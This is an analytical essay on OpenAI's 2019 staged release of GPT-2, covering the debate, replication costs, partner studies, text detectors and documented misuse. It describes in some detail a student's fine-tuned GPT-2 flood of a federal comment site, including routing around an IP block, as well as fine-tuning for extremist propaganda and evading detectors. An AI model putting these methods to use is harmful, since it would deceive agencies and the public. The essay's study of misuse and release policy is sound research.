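Other critics objected to withholding the model without taking a position on how dangerous it was. Anandkumar told The Verge, in an article The Lowdown Blog reposted as *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019), that withholding such models "put academics at a big disadvantage". Universities can rarely afford to train a model this large, so they depend on the companies that can. She thought students and researchers in marginalised communities would suffer most, while a malicious group could rebuild the model from published ideas.

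Howard estimated the cost of copying GPT-2. OpenAI's previous model had taken a month to train on eight graphics processors. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed it would need 80 processors for a month. At $7.34 an hour for a server with eight, ten servers would cost about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight processors and a computer for about $20,000. These estimates were rough, since Howard had to assume that better training methods would offset the longer training GPT-2 probably needed. But they suggested that secrecy would stop small organisations and not the foreign governments he feared most. Several groups built copies within months.

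Zhang and EFF also worried about the precedent. Researchers check surprising results by running each other's code, and Zhang feared that others would follow OpenAI's example and stop sharing their code. EFF thought that private laboratories already had too many reasons to keep data and code to themselves, and that OpenAI had weakened the social pressure to publish. It asked OpenAI to at least give academics the full model.

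Askell and Brundage joined Anandkumar on a panel that the podcaster Sam Charrington published on 25 February as *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model*. VentureBeat reported them as saying that OpenAI was being cautious because it was not highly confident that good uses would outnumber bad ones, and that it had considered giving access to vetted researchers or companies. OpenAI began giving such access in May. The disagreement was largely about the burden of proof. OpenAI wanted to be confident of a benefit before it published, while Anandkumar wanted good evidence that secrecy would help before anyone gave up openness.

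OpenAI called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer security practice in which someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and publishes the details once the maker has had time to fix it. EFF thought the comparison useless, because no company could repair society's vulnerability to fake text and OpenAI had set no date for publication. Howard found it more helpful. He compared an unannounced release to a zero-day attack, which exploits a flaw before anyone has had a chance to prepare, and thought a couple of months' warning was worth having. The value of the delay depended on what people did with it, and EFF argued that they could do little without the model. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had helped to build a copy, made the same complaint in August. He told MIT Technology Review that models like GPT-2 were the best tools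 for detecting their own text, so withholding them slowed down countermeasures more than copying (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019).

### Those who approved

Those who approved of the staged release often valued it as an experiment, whatever they thought about the danger. Zelikman at first favoured openness, but came to think the field should practise on a case with limited consequences before it met a serious one. He proposed lending the model to non-profit institutions under contract. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release had been "a useful experiment" that raised many subtle questions about how to publish risky work. OpenAI belonged to the Partnership, so he was not disinterested. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, argued that the strategy had started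 a much-needed conversation whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous enough to withhold.

Others approved with reservations. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the intention but questioned the publicity. He had more sympathy with the method, since his institute had held back the larger versions of its own fake-news generator, Grover.

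Security researchers' views are harder to establish. Brundage wrote in 2025 that "many security experts at the time thanked us for this caution" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). This is plausible, because security researchers are used to delaying publication and private thanks would leave little trace. But he named nobody and was defending a decision he had helped to make, so his remark is some evidence that such experts existed and very little evidence of how many there were.

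Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, told Zelikman he was sad that tinkerers could no longer build applications or companies on GPT-2, although he thought OpenAI had acted responsibly so far.

### Which of them made a forecast?

In terms of the earlier inequality, (p₁ − p₀) × H > C, critics who disputed the danger thought that serious misuse was unlikely even if OpenAI published the weights (a small p₁), or that it would do little harm (a small H). Those who disputed the remedy thought that withholding the weights made little difference (p₀ close to p₁) or had too many drawbacks (a large C). Only the first group made a forecast about harm. EFF's complaints about secrecy, for example, would apply whether or not anyone misused GPT-2.

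Some people made claims of both kinds. Lipton had thought text generators posed some risk since 2015, when he trained one to write product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. But he thought any of dozens of laboratories might make an advance like GPT-2 within a month or two, so he could not see what OpenAI achieved by withholding it. People worried about misuse also made forecasts, some bolder than Zhang's.

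| Who | What they expected | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang | GPT-2's text is too weak to misuse directly, and the public will learn to distrust fakes | A damaging campaign that relied on GPT-2 |
| Lipton | GPT-2 adds little to the risk from similar models | Misuse that other models of the time could not have supported |
| Howard | People will certainly use the technology maliciously | Years without a known case, though secret use could go unnoticed |
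| Zelikman | If someone publishes a complete text generator, realistic fake posts will flood sites such as Reddit | Such sites carrying on much as before |

None of the four gave a probability or said when any harm would occur, though Lipton, Howard and Zelikman did guess how many months it would take others to match GPT-2. Howard's forecast is also much easier to fulfil than Zelikman's, because a single spammer would make it true. Howard and Zhang could both be right if people misused GPT-2 in small ways that did little damage.

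## Could others copy the model anyway?

Withholding a model prevents harm only while the people who would misuse it cannot get an equivalent. Once a spammer can download a similar model elsewhere, the effect of withholding (p₁ − p₀ in the earlier inequality) is close to zero. Withholding stops working sooner against anyone who can train a copy privately, even if no copy is ever published.

In February, OpenAI predicted, without giving a number or date, that its strategy would initially limit how many organisations copied and published GPT-2. An assistant professor at New York University was bolder, telling the press that one person with enough computing power could do it within a month or two. Solaiman and colleagues later admitted that OpenAI had not known how soon others would publish. It had trouble finding out even during the release, because laboratories usually keep results private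 until they publish a paper.

### What a copy required

A group needed code, data and computing power to train a copy. OpenAI withheld its training code and most of its dataset, but it described in its paper how it had collected the data. The code it released with the small model also defined the model's structure. Connor Leahy, a German undergraduate who tried to copy GPT-2, told Shevlane that this code was "basically 80% of what you need".

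Computing power was the main obstacle. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, reconstructs the original bill in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026). OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPUs, processors designed for machine learning, for 168 hours at about $8 an hour each:

32 × 168 × $8 ≈ $43,000

Few students could pay that, but Google was giving computing power away. The three university teams and companies that published large rivals to GPT-2 in 2019 all trained them on Google's cloud service, as did Leahy. Aaron Gokaslan, who worked on one of these models, told Shevlane that GPT-2 was "really good marketing" for Google's TPUs. Training code must be written for a particular kind of processor, so people who built on a model trained on TPUs were likely to keep renting them. OpenAI's forecast addressed which researchers had the technical ability to copy GPT-2 but did not mention suppliers with a commercial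 reason to help them.

### The copies and rivals of 2019

| Date | Model and makers | Parameters | Weights available to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Grover, University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Largest version about the size of the full GPT-2 | Smaller versions at first, the largest in September |
| Early June | Leahy's copy, Technical University of Munich | 1.5 billion | None for the full-sized model |
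| August | Megatron-LM, Nvidia | 8.3 billion | None |
| 22 August | OpenGPT-2, Brown University | 1.5 billion | Full model |
| September | CTRL, Salesforce | 1.6 billion | Full model |

Grover's makers built it in only about two months, from April to late May. They trained it on news articles with their headlines and web addresses, so a user could supply a headline and an address and get a matching story. In their tests, people rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. The team published its training code, which OpenAI had not done, and gave the largest model to researchers who emailed the lead author, Rowan Zellers. He vetted them largely by searching for their names on Google.

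Leahy had never used a TPU or a Transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimated that the project took about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, plus free computing he valued at around $43,000. He announced that he would publish his model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

Jack Clark and two of GPT-2's creators talked to Leahy for an hour about possible misuse, including Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy still leaned towards publishing his model. Then he spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very capable AI safe. Shlegeris thought that publishing this model would do little direct harm, but that researchers needed to get used to respecting each other's caution before someone built a truly dangerous system. Leahy agreed at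 once and did not release the model.

His copy was also much worse than he had believed. In *Addendum*, a follow-up post, he reported a perplexity of 109 on the LAMBADA test, against 8.6 for GPT-2 (lower is better). His score was worse than the record GPT-2 had beaten. He doubted that his model was as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, so the difference came from training details, such as settings that OpenAI had not published. He thought the faults were easy to fix, and Zellers told Shevlane that another month and more data would have made the result much better.

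Keeping this model private therefore prevented very little misuse. A commenter on *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, called the decision "purely symbolic". Leahy did worry that someone might use his model as a shortcut to a better one. The episode is mainly evidence that OpenAI and its allies could persuade an outsider who was willing to listen.

Nvidia's Megatron-LM was more than five times the size of GPT-2. Nvidia published the training code but withheld the weights, a decision that a senior OpenAI employee attributed to fear of bad publicity. Nvidia makes its money from processors, so it had a stronger reason to help people train large models than to give them a finished one. Gokaslan thought that a high-school student with Nvidia's code and enough money could train something like GPT-2.

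When OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model on 20 August, it wrote that coordination between laboratories was "difficult, but possible". It had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Nobody had published a full-size model by then, but Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen did so on 22 August.

*OpenGPT-2* (2019), by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes a replication of GPT-2 by two master's students with no experience of language modelling. They adapted Grover's code and rebuilt OpenAI's dataset from Reddit links. They estimated that one training run cost about $50,000, the same as Jeremy Howard's rough estimate in February. The whole project used about $500,000 of free computing because they trained ten versions, the first of which turned out best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that someone willing to wait over a month could replicate the model for less than $10,000. Their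 model generally scored slightly below the full GPT-2 and above the 774-million-parameter version.

They said they published because a great many others could do the same and because large models were the best defence against synthetic text. They had emailed GPT-2's creators for technical advice but received no reply, and they did not discuss their plans with OpenAI's policy staff. OpenAI had a chance to dissuade Leahy because he announced his plans weeks ahead.

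Salesforce's CTRL came with labels, or control codes, that let a user choose the kind of text, for example a post in the style of Reddit's conspiracy forum. This weakened sceptics' argument that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be useful for deception. Before publishing, Salesforce consulted the Partnership on AI but not OpenAI's policy team. Salesforce asked users not to promote violence or hate, but acknowledged that the request had no legal force. The Grover team released its largest model the same month, reasoning that this could do little harm now that similar models were public.

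### Those who held back

Several other groups could have published a large model earlier but chose not to. Hugging Face said in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. One of its staff told Shevlane that going first would have been unfair because the company had borrowed so much from GPT-2. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, thought people overemphasised the risk of fake news, but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters for work on detection and did not publish it.

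These cases complicate the objection that secrecy was pointless because others could copy GPT-2. That objection rests on the assumption that OpenAI could not affect p₀, the probability of misuse if it withholds the model. But OpenAI withheld GPT-2 publicly and gave its reasons, which led some competitors to withhold their own models and so lowered p₀. Withholding GPT-2 also raised p₀ a little by making the model famous. Leahy told Shevlane that the mystery around GPT-2 had made copying it "much cooler".

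### Does publishing a generator help defenders?

Zellers thought the greatest danger was not releasing such models. He expected adversaries to build good text generators eventually, and his team had found that the best detector of Grover's text was Grover itself, retrained to tell real articles from fake ones. He argued that if researchers could not study strong generators, they would have no defense when adversaries had them. In *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers (2019) also sketched a shared decision process in which reviewers would study a smaller model's code and then vote on whether to publish the weights.

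Solaiman and colleagues agreed that publication had benefits, but replied that it also enables misuse and that no defence is impenetrable. They also disputed the technical premise. OpenAI's detector worked better when built on RoBERTa, a model designed to analyse text and poorly suited to writing it, than when built on a version of GPT-2 with the same capacity.

If OpenAI was right about this, defenders mostly need a large supply of the generator's text, which a developer can release without the weights. In May, OpenAI published about 250,000 samples for each model size and sampling method it used. Samples can train a detector but are of little use to someone who wants new propaganda on a chosen subject. However, an attacker can fine-tune a model until its text looks different from the samples, and researchers need the weights to find out what such text looks like. OpenAI lent its larger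 models to a few partners partly to study this.

Both sides accepted that some researchers should have the weights before the public did, but they disagreed about how many. OpenAI named four partner institutions, with which it had negotiated at length, while Zellers was willing to help almost any researcher who wrote to him. His approach let more people work on defences, but it would have done little to stop a spammer using a plausible name. Shevlane adds that an attacker might have been able to recover the generator from Grover's published detectors, which were adapted from it.

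### How many months did the delay buy?

Shevlane estimates that a malicious person would have had to wait about four to seven months to download a model similar to the full GPT-2. Counting from 14 February, OpenGPT-2 appeared after just over six months and CTRL after about seven. Someone willing to deceive Zellers might have obtained the largest Grover after three and a half months. For an ordinary member of the public, about six months is a reasonable single estimate. OpenAI withheld the full model for another eleven weeks, from 22 August to 5 November, but this kept almost nothing from people who knew OpenGPT-2 was available.

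The delay was shorter for groups with money and expertise. Grover took two months to build, so a well-funded team that started on the day of the announcement could perhaps have had its own model by mid-April. AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, treats the Brown students' success as showing that a skilled attacker with enough computing power could have done the same, though nobody has shown that one did. The delay mainly affected people who could run a model but not train one, a group more likely to include small-time spammers than intelligence services. Solaiman and colleagues likewise concluded that staged release would primarily affect misusers with low or moderate skill and resources.

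OpenAI's forecast was therefore right in the limited sense that nobody published an equivalent in the first six months, though several groups had built one. The New York University professor's guess of a month or two was a little too short, but it was closer to how soon others could build an equivalent than to how soon they would publish one. The senior OpenAI employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models contributed to the final release, and OpenAI acknowledged in November that "motivated actors can replicate language models without model release".

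### The cost of a copy today

In January 2026 Karpathy trained a model that beat the full GPT-2 for about $73, in three hours on a single machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors. By March, contributors to *nanochat*, his project for training small language models, had cut this to two hours and about $48, or around $15 on spare capacity that the cloud provider can take back at any time. The comparison uses average scores on 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning, so it does not directly measure how convincing the text is. A $20 figure from 2024 was the cost of reproducing the smallest GPT-2, as Willison noted.

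Karpathy credits the fall to better processors, software, training methods and data together. From $43,000 to $73 in seven years is a factor of about 600, or 2.5 a year. At that rate, someone with a budget of B dollars can afford to train an equivalent after

t = ln(43,000 / B) / ln(2.5) years

which gives 1.6 years for $10,000, 4.1 years for $1,000 and 6.6 years for $100. A model that cost a hundred times as much to train would add five years to each figure, if costs fell equally fast. Withholding an expensive model can therefore buy much more time than withholding a cheap one.

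These are upper limits, because a person with no budget can use a model as soon as one capable group gives it away. That happened to GPT-2 after six months, before the price had fallen much. Falling costs make it more likely by increasing the number of groups that must all hold back. Suppose, for illustration, that each group able to build a model has an independent 10% chance of publishing it. The chance that none of them publishes is 59% with five groups (0.9⁵) and about 0.5% with fifty. A developer that withholds a model can expect to lose control of the timing as training gets cheaper, so any protective work that depends on the delay has to be done early.

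## What did OpenAI and its partners learn during the nine months?

OpenAI used part of the delay to study GPT-2, and shared the unreleased versions with four academic institutions to study as well. Irene Solaiman, Miles Brundage and colleagues described the results in a report that OpenAI published in August 2019 and updated in November. By then OpenAI had evidence on some matters it could only guess at in February, such as whether readers would believe the model's text. Several findings suggested that people could misuse GPT-2, but OpenAI still released the full model, mainly because the last increase in size seemed to add little and OpenAI had not seen anyone do harm with the smaller versions.

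### The partners and their contract

Each partner had its own subject, as OpenAI explained in August:

- Cornell University studied whether people believe false news stories written by GPT-2.
- The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies explored how extremists might use the model.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software can still recognise GPT-2's text after someone fine-tunes the model, and whether a detector made for one model works on another.
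- The University of Oregon developed tests for bias.

Partners could use the model only for non-commercial research that OpenAI had approved. According to the summary of the contract by Solaiman and colleagues, they also had to update OpenAI every four weeks and show it any paper before submission. The contract let outsiders examine the full model while its weights remained unpublished, as critics such as EFF had asked. But OpenAI still decided who got access and for what purpose, so the contract did not allow the independent scrutiny that publication does.

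When OpenAI explained the final release in November, it cited results from Cornell and Middlebury but none from Texas or Oregon.

### Did readers believe the stories?

The Cornell work consisted of three experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Kreps, McCain and Brundage published the full results in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), a year after the release. Brundage worked for OpenAI, which provided early access to GPT-2 under a non-disclosure agreement. But Kreps paid for the work from her own research funds, and the team made its data public.

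In the first experiment, in the summer of 2019, the researchers gave GPT-2 the first sentence or two of a New York Times story about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had it write the rest. They then picked the best results by hand, looking for good grammar, correct facts and a consistent subject. They complained about some of the outputs, including one that changed subject from Kim Jong Un to green Easter cake.

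In August, OpenAI reported one result from this work. In one group of readers, 72% judged the GPT-2 story credible, compared with 83% for the real article. MIT Technology Review described the 72% as readers' average response to GPT-2's stories, but it came from this group alone. About 125 people read each story, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 21 percentage points. The GPT-2 story also probably came from the 355-million-parameter model, which had been public since May, so the result gave little information about the larger models OpenAI was still withholding.

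Picking samples by hand is a reasonable way to test what a patient propagandist could achieve, since a propagandist would do the same. But the selection seems to have been fairly loose. The appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* gives examples of errors that led the researchers to reject stories, including an invented congressional committee and the claim that "DPRK" is the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Both errors also appear in stories that the appendix lists as shown to readers.

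The Cornell researchers wrote for the think tank Brookings that people could spot mistakes in a story's grammar or facts and still conclude that it was authentic. Kreps and Miles McCain argued in *Not Your Father's Bots*, Majalla's reprint of their Foreign Affairs article, that the details hardly matter as long as readers absorb the opening, where a human has put the main lie. The rest only has to look plausible. This makes GPT-2's errors less reassuring, but it also means the model contributes less. In the experiment, every synthetic story began with real reporting from the New York Times, which must have lent it some credibility, and a propagandist would still have to think of the lie.

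In October 2019 the researchers tested typical stories instead of the best ones. They worked with OpenAI to generate 300 stories from each of the three larger models. A short program removed stray advertisements and unfinished last sentences, but no one filtered the stories for quality. About 200 people rated each model's output, each reading a different story. The researchers combined ratings of qualities such as believability and accuracy into a credibility score out of ten.

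| Model | Respondents | Average credibility |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 203 | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 199 | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 207 | 6.91 |

The smallest of these models scored significantly lower than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.956). If those two were equally credible, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 96% of the time.

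This doesn't show that the two models were equally credible. Suppose individual scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, which is a guess. The standard error of the difference between the two averages would then be

2 × √(1/199 + 1/207) ≈ 0.2

and a 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.2 to 0.6. The data would fit a full model that was slightly less credible than the 774-million-parameter one, but also a rise nearly as large as the 0.65 points between the two smaller models. OpenAI was entitled to say that the increase seemed low, but a survey of this size could not rule out a moderate one.

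All the stories also continued the same piece of news, on a subject most Americans know few details about. GPT-2 might have done worse on local news, where readers can recognise invented names, or better on celebrity gossip. The October survey included no human-written stories for comparison, so we can't tell from the full model's score of 6.91 how close it came to a journalist. About 60% of the respondents had college degrees, roughly twice the share in the general population. Graduates were harder to convince in another of the team's surveys, so a representative sample might have found GPT-2 more credible.

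The other survey, in September, tested whether the stories changed people's opinions. Its 1,506 participants read about a caravan of migrants heading for the American border, either in articles from the Huffington Post, the Associated Press and Fox News or in GPT-2's continuations of them. The researchers had generated 20 continuations and used the ones that two people ranked highest. Some participants also saw a warning that the article might be false or written by AI. Participants' politics affected which stories they found credible, but reading the stories did little to change their views on policy.

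This is the most reassuring of the Cornell results, although OpenAI did not cite it when it released the model. If people believe a fake story but don't change their minds, the harm may be smaller than the credibility scores suggest. But one article is limited exposure to propaganda, and propagandists don't always aim to change minds. The researchers noted in their Brookings article that Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake accounts during the 2016 American election, was trying to entrench people's attitudes rather than change them. A survey that looks for changed opinions after one story would probably miss that effect.

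### Fine-tuning for propaganda

CTEC studied a more specialised misuse by fine-tuning versions of GPT-2 on writing from four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and examining whether the output kept to each ideology. This is a harder test than fluency, because a model can reproduce a movement's vocabulary and still contradict its beliefs in ways its followers would notice.

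The researchers found that fine-tuned models could write synthetic propaganda for these ideologies. OpenAI wrote in November that extremist groups could misuse GPT-2. In February it had demonstrated fine-tuning only with Amazon reviews, and now it had evidence that the same method worked for extremist propaganda.

CTEC's experiment showed that this misuse was possible, but not that it would help extremists much or that the text would win anyone over. Extremist movements already had enough human-written propaganda for the researchers to fine-tune the models on, so a shortage of writing was probably not the movements' main obstacle. GPT-2 might have been more useful for producing many variations of propaganda, which could get past filters that look for known texts.

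This kind of misuse requires the weights, or a developer that lets outside users retrain its model. CTEC continued this work with OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, which the company offered through an interface without publishing the weights (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020, *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*).

### Could software catch the text?

Releasing GPT-2 would be less risky if websites could reliably recognise its text and remove it. Solaiman and colleagues cited research in which people without help recognised generated text with 54% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 72% when people used GLTR, a tool that colours each word according to how probable a language model rates it.

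OpenAI's simplest detector counted words and pairs of words, and learned which were more common in GPT-2's text than in human writing. It classified 88% of texts correctly when the synthetic ones came from the smallest model, but only 74% when they came from the largest. Those figures rose to 97% and 93% when OpenAI generated the text with top-k sampling, choosing each word from the 40 most likely. This tends to make text more coherent and so more convincing to readers, but it also leaves out rare words that people sometimes use, which can make the text easier for software to detect.

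The stronger detector that OpenAI published in November was a version of RoBERTa, the text-analysis model mentioned earlier, trained to distinguish the full GPT-2's output from pages in WebText. It was right about 95% of the time. OpenAI found that training it on text from several sampling methods and from larger models made it more reliable. But it needed about 70 words to exceed 90% accuracy, so it would be less useful against the short fake comments that worried Eric Zelikman.

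Fine-tuning is another way to evade detection. OpenAI had earlier tried a method that flagged a text if GPT-2 assigned it a high enough total probability. The method was right 83 to 85% of the time on text from the original model with top-k sampling, but only 76% after OpenAI fine-tuned the generator on Amazon reviews and left the detector unchanged. The drop shows that a detector's accuracy on the original GPT-2 may overstate its accuracy on the versions that misusers would run, though it doesn't show how far the RoBERTa detector's accuracy would fall.

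Even 95% is much less useful than it sounds. OpenAI measured it on a test set in which half the texts were synthetic, whereas on most websites in 2019 nearly all of them were human. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 texts are synthetic, and that the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It then flags

- 95 of the 100 synthetic texts
- 495 of the 9,900 human texts

Only 95 of the 590 flags, or 16%, are correct. A website that deleted everything the detector flagged would delete about five genuine texts for every synthetic one. The table shows the same calculation for other accuracy levels, again assuming the detector is equally accurate on both kinds of text.

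| Accuracy | Synthetic texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 76 | 2,376 | 3% |
| 95% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 99.9% | about 100 | about 10 | 91% |
| 99.99% | about 100 | about 1 | 99% |

This is why OpenAI wrote in August that a working system would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99% accurate. In November it acknowledged that its detector was not good enough to use alone, and recommended combining it with human judgement, public education and metadata, such as when a text was posted and from which account.

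A website can do better by judging accounts instead of single texts. On an account with 20 posts, a detector that is right 95% of the time will flag about 19 if they are all synthetic and about one if a person wrote them all. CTEC reached a similar conclusion about propaganda. Detectors did poorly on its synthetic texts, but they could still give experts reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was using a generator. Judging accounts is less reliable than in the 20-post example, because a detector's errors are not independent. For example, it may repeatedly flag someone who writes in an unusually formulaic way.

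OpenAI published the detector, which helped researchers improve on it but also let people misusing GPT-2 test their text against it before posting. OpenAI expected detection to become harder as models grew.

### Who was trying to misuse it?

OpenAI also wanted to know whether anyone was actually trying to misuse the public versions. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential misusers into three tiers:

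- people with little skill and few resources, who may have ideological motives or just be curious
- people with moderate programming skills and resources, who could build something like a spam tool
- advanced persistent threats, a term from computer security for highly skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those backed by governments

Unskilled people can still do damage. The standard example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and soon removed after users taught it to post offensive messages. GPT-2 didn't learn from its users, so they couldn't corrupt it that way, but they could give it malicious prompts.

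OpenAI monitored public forums where people often organise disinformation and harassment. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, especially after the publicity in February, but this had declined by the May release. The people discussing it seemed to understand little about machine learning and showed no sign of having the means to carry out their ideas. Some talked about using the model for spam and phishing, but in November OpenAI said it had found no instances of misuse and no code or documentation for it.

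Solaiman and colleagues concluded that low-skilled actors were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had thought. This is one of the few places where OpenAI said evidence had changed its estimate of the danger. The finding seems credible, partly because these people could easily have experimented with the model without installing anything. In May, an engineer named Adam King had launched TalkToTransformer.com, where anyone could type a prompt and read GPT-2's continuation, though producing thousands of posts on a chosen theme still required some programming.

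The monitoring revealed much less about the most capable groups. Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose OpenAI had thought there was a 20% chance that a certain kind of actor was misusing GPT-2, and that it would notice such misuse with probability d. If it notices nothing, the chance becomes

0.2 × (1 − d) / (1 − 0.2d)

For amateurs who talk openly, d might be 0.8, and the chance falls from 20% to about 5%. For an intelligence agency, d might be 0.1, and the chance falls only to about 18%. OpenAI knew that several governments were experimenting with GPT-2 and other language models, though governments may do this for harmless reasons, such as defence. In November, it acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats.

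OpenAI was also watching people use weaker models than the one it was about to release. The 774-million-parameter version had been public for only eleven weeks, which is little time for someone to build a spam business and for others to detect it. OpenGPT-2, a full-sized model, was released two days after that version and gave OpenAI an unplanned chance to see what people did with a model of that size, although far fewer people had heard of it.

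### Did the findings justify release?

Only two of the five findings OpenAI listed when it released the full model clearly favoured releasing it. These were the small rise in credibility from the previous model and the lack of strong evidence of misuse. The Middlebury and detection results were reasons for caution. The remaining finding had little to do with deliberate misuse. OpenAI had probed GPT-2 for biases about gender, race and religion, and concluded that AI researchers needed better standards for studying bias.

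OpenAI used the evidence on credibility in two ways. In August, in the post announcing the 774-million-parameter version, it said that studies of readers made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". In November it said that the Cornell scores made it more inclined to release the full model. These statements are compatible because the first was about how convincing such text is in general, and the second was about how much the last increase in size added. If a model that scores 6.72 is already available to everyone, the relevant harm from releasing one that scores 6.91 is only the harm it adds.

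That is a good argument for the final step, but it is weaker as a general policy, because a developer that compares each model only with the previous one can take a series of small, apparently harmless steps and end up with a model it would never have released all at once. The pauses between releases were supposed to prevent this, but the measurements came late. The larger rise in credibility was between the 355- and 774-million-parameter models, and the Cornell team measured it in October, two months after OpenAI had released the 774-million-parameter model. The survey could inform only the last decision, and by then other groups had published models of similar size.

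Credibility is also only part of what makes a text generator useful to a misuser. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely if text generators became more reliable and coherent, but it did not report how much less time someone would spend discarding bad output with the full model than with the 774-million-parameter one. Solaiman and colleagues had proposed measuring how much time and expertise GPT-2 saved, but none of the findings OpenAI listed in November included that measurement.

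It is also unclear what finding would have stopped the release, because OpenAI stated no threshold. In August it had said that a partner's results could change its plan. Middlebury then showed that people could fine-tune GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda, and OpenAI kept to its plan. It may have reasoned that extremists could do much the same with models that were already public, but it did not say so. The studies can therefore show that release was defensible, but not that OpenAI released the model because of them.

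OpenAI's case for release was stronger when it also counted the benefits. MIT Technology Review reported that by August people were using the smaller models to complete code, correct grammar and develop systems that answer medical questions. One code-completion tool, Deep TabNine, came out in July. But if the last increase in size did little to help propagandists, it may not have helped programmers much either. The clearest benefit of the November release was that researchers could test and fine-tune the full GPT-2, and try to detect its output, without first negotiating a contract with OpenAI.

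## Did the feared misuse happen?

By 2026 people had used language models for all four purposes OpenAI listed in February 2019, but the well-documented cases mostly involve much stronger models than GPT-2. Propagandists have generally produced large amounts of text, most of which seems to have gone unread. The strongest evidence of harm to particular people comes from fraud and phishing.

It is harder to say what people did with GPT-2 itself after November 2019. Anyone could download the full model and run it privately, so OpenAI could not see what they used it to write. Developers can see how people use the models they host, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and their threat reports describe accounts banned for misusing those models. For GPT-2, the best evidence comes from experiments. The most striking one took place in the last days before OpenAI released the full model.

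### Fake comments on a government website

Before making certain decisions, US federal agencies must ask the public for comments and consider the relevant ones. Max Weiss, then a 21-year-old Harvard student, had learned how much advocacy groups valued these consultations and realised how easily a bot could flood one with fake comments. He told the Harvard Gazette (2020) that he wanted agencies to understand the potential consequences of their policies. He chose a consultation on Idaho's plan to add work requirements to Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes.

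Weiss, in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, describes what he did:

1. He downloaded 18,896 comments on similar plans in 17 other states, and replaced the names of those states, their cities and their governors with Idaho's.
2. He fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on these comments and generated 179,034 new ones.
3. He read 2,082 of the new comments and picked out 1,001 that were coherent and relevant.
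4. From 26 to 30 October 2019, a simple program on an old laptop submitted them at random intervals. The website seems to have started blocking the laptop's address after 897 comments, so the program sent the other 104 through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt.

Weiss submitted 55.3% of the 1,810 comments the consultation received. Some of his comments mentioned the cost to the state or the burden of paperwork, while others described invented lives, such as a 35-year career in social work. On 4 November, the first working day after the consultation closed, Weiss told the agency which comments were his and withdrew them.

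He also tested whether people could recognise the fake comments. He recruited participants on Mechanical Turk and kept the 108 who correctly classified at least five of six easy examples. Each then judged 20 comments, drawn at random from 50 of his fake comments and 50 that others had submitted. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than chance. They tended to assume that a person had written each comment, so they recognised 67% of the human comments but only 31% of the fake ones.

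Eric Zelikman had predicted this kind of misuse in February, while Hugh Zhang had thought GPT-2's samples too weak to misuse directly. Even the smallest version, with fine-tuning and some selection, was good enough for short comments. That version had been available for anyone to download since February, so withholding the larger ones did nothing to prevent this misuse.

Weiss rejected about half of the generated comments he read. At 13.5 seconds each, the average in his survey, reading all 2,082 would have taken just under eight hours. Writing 1,001 comments by hand at five minutes each would take about 83 hours. On those assumptions, GPT-2 cut the labour by about nine-tenths, not counting the time Weiss spent preparing the data. Solaiman and colleagues had suggested measuring misuse potential in this way. Weiss put the cost of the operation, excluding the survey, at under $100. He thought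 software could select the comments for a larger campaign, but did not test this.

Weiss's experiment tested whether fake comments could get onto the website and past human readers, not whether they would change a decision. An agency has to consider the arguments in the comments but does not have to side with the majority, so a thousand restatements of familiar arguments might mainly waste its staff's time. Febrizio (2023), writing for a centre at George Washington University that studies regulation, thought existing safeguards made it unlikely that even ChatGPT would create new problems for these consultations. That view is compatible with Weiss's result.

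### News and posts from stronger models

By 2026, companies were selling fake news as a service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) traces about 70 fake news websites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The operators used Claude to write articles and to rewrite real ones, sometimes giving the same story opposite political slants for different audiences. They also ran fake social media accounts to promote the articles.

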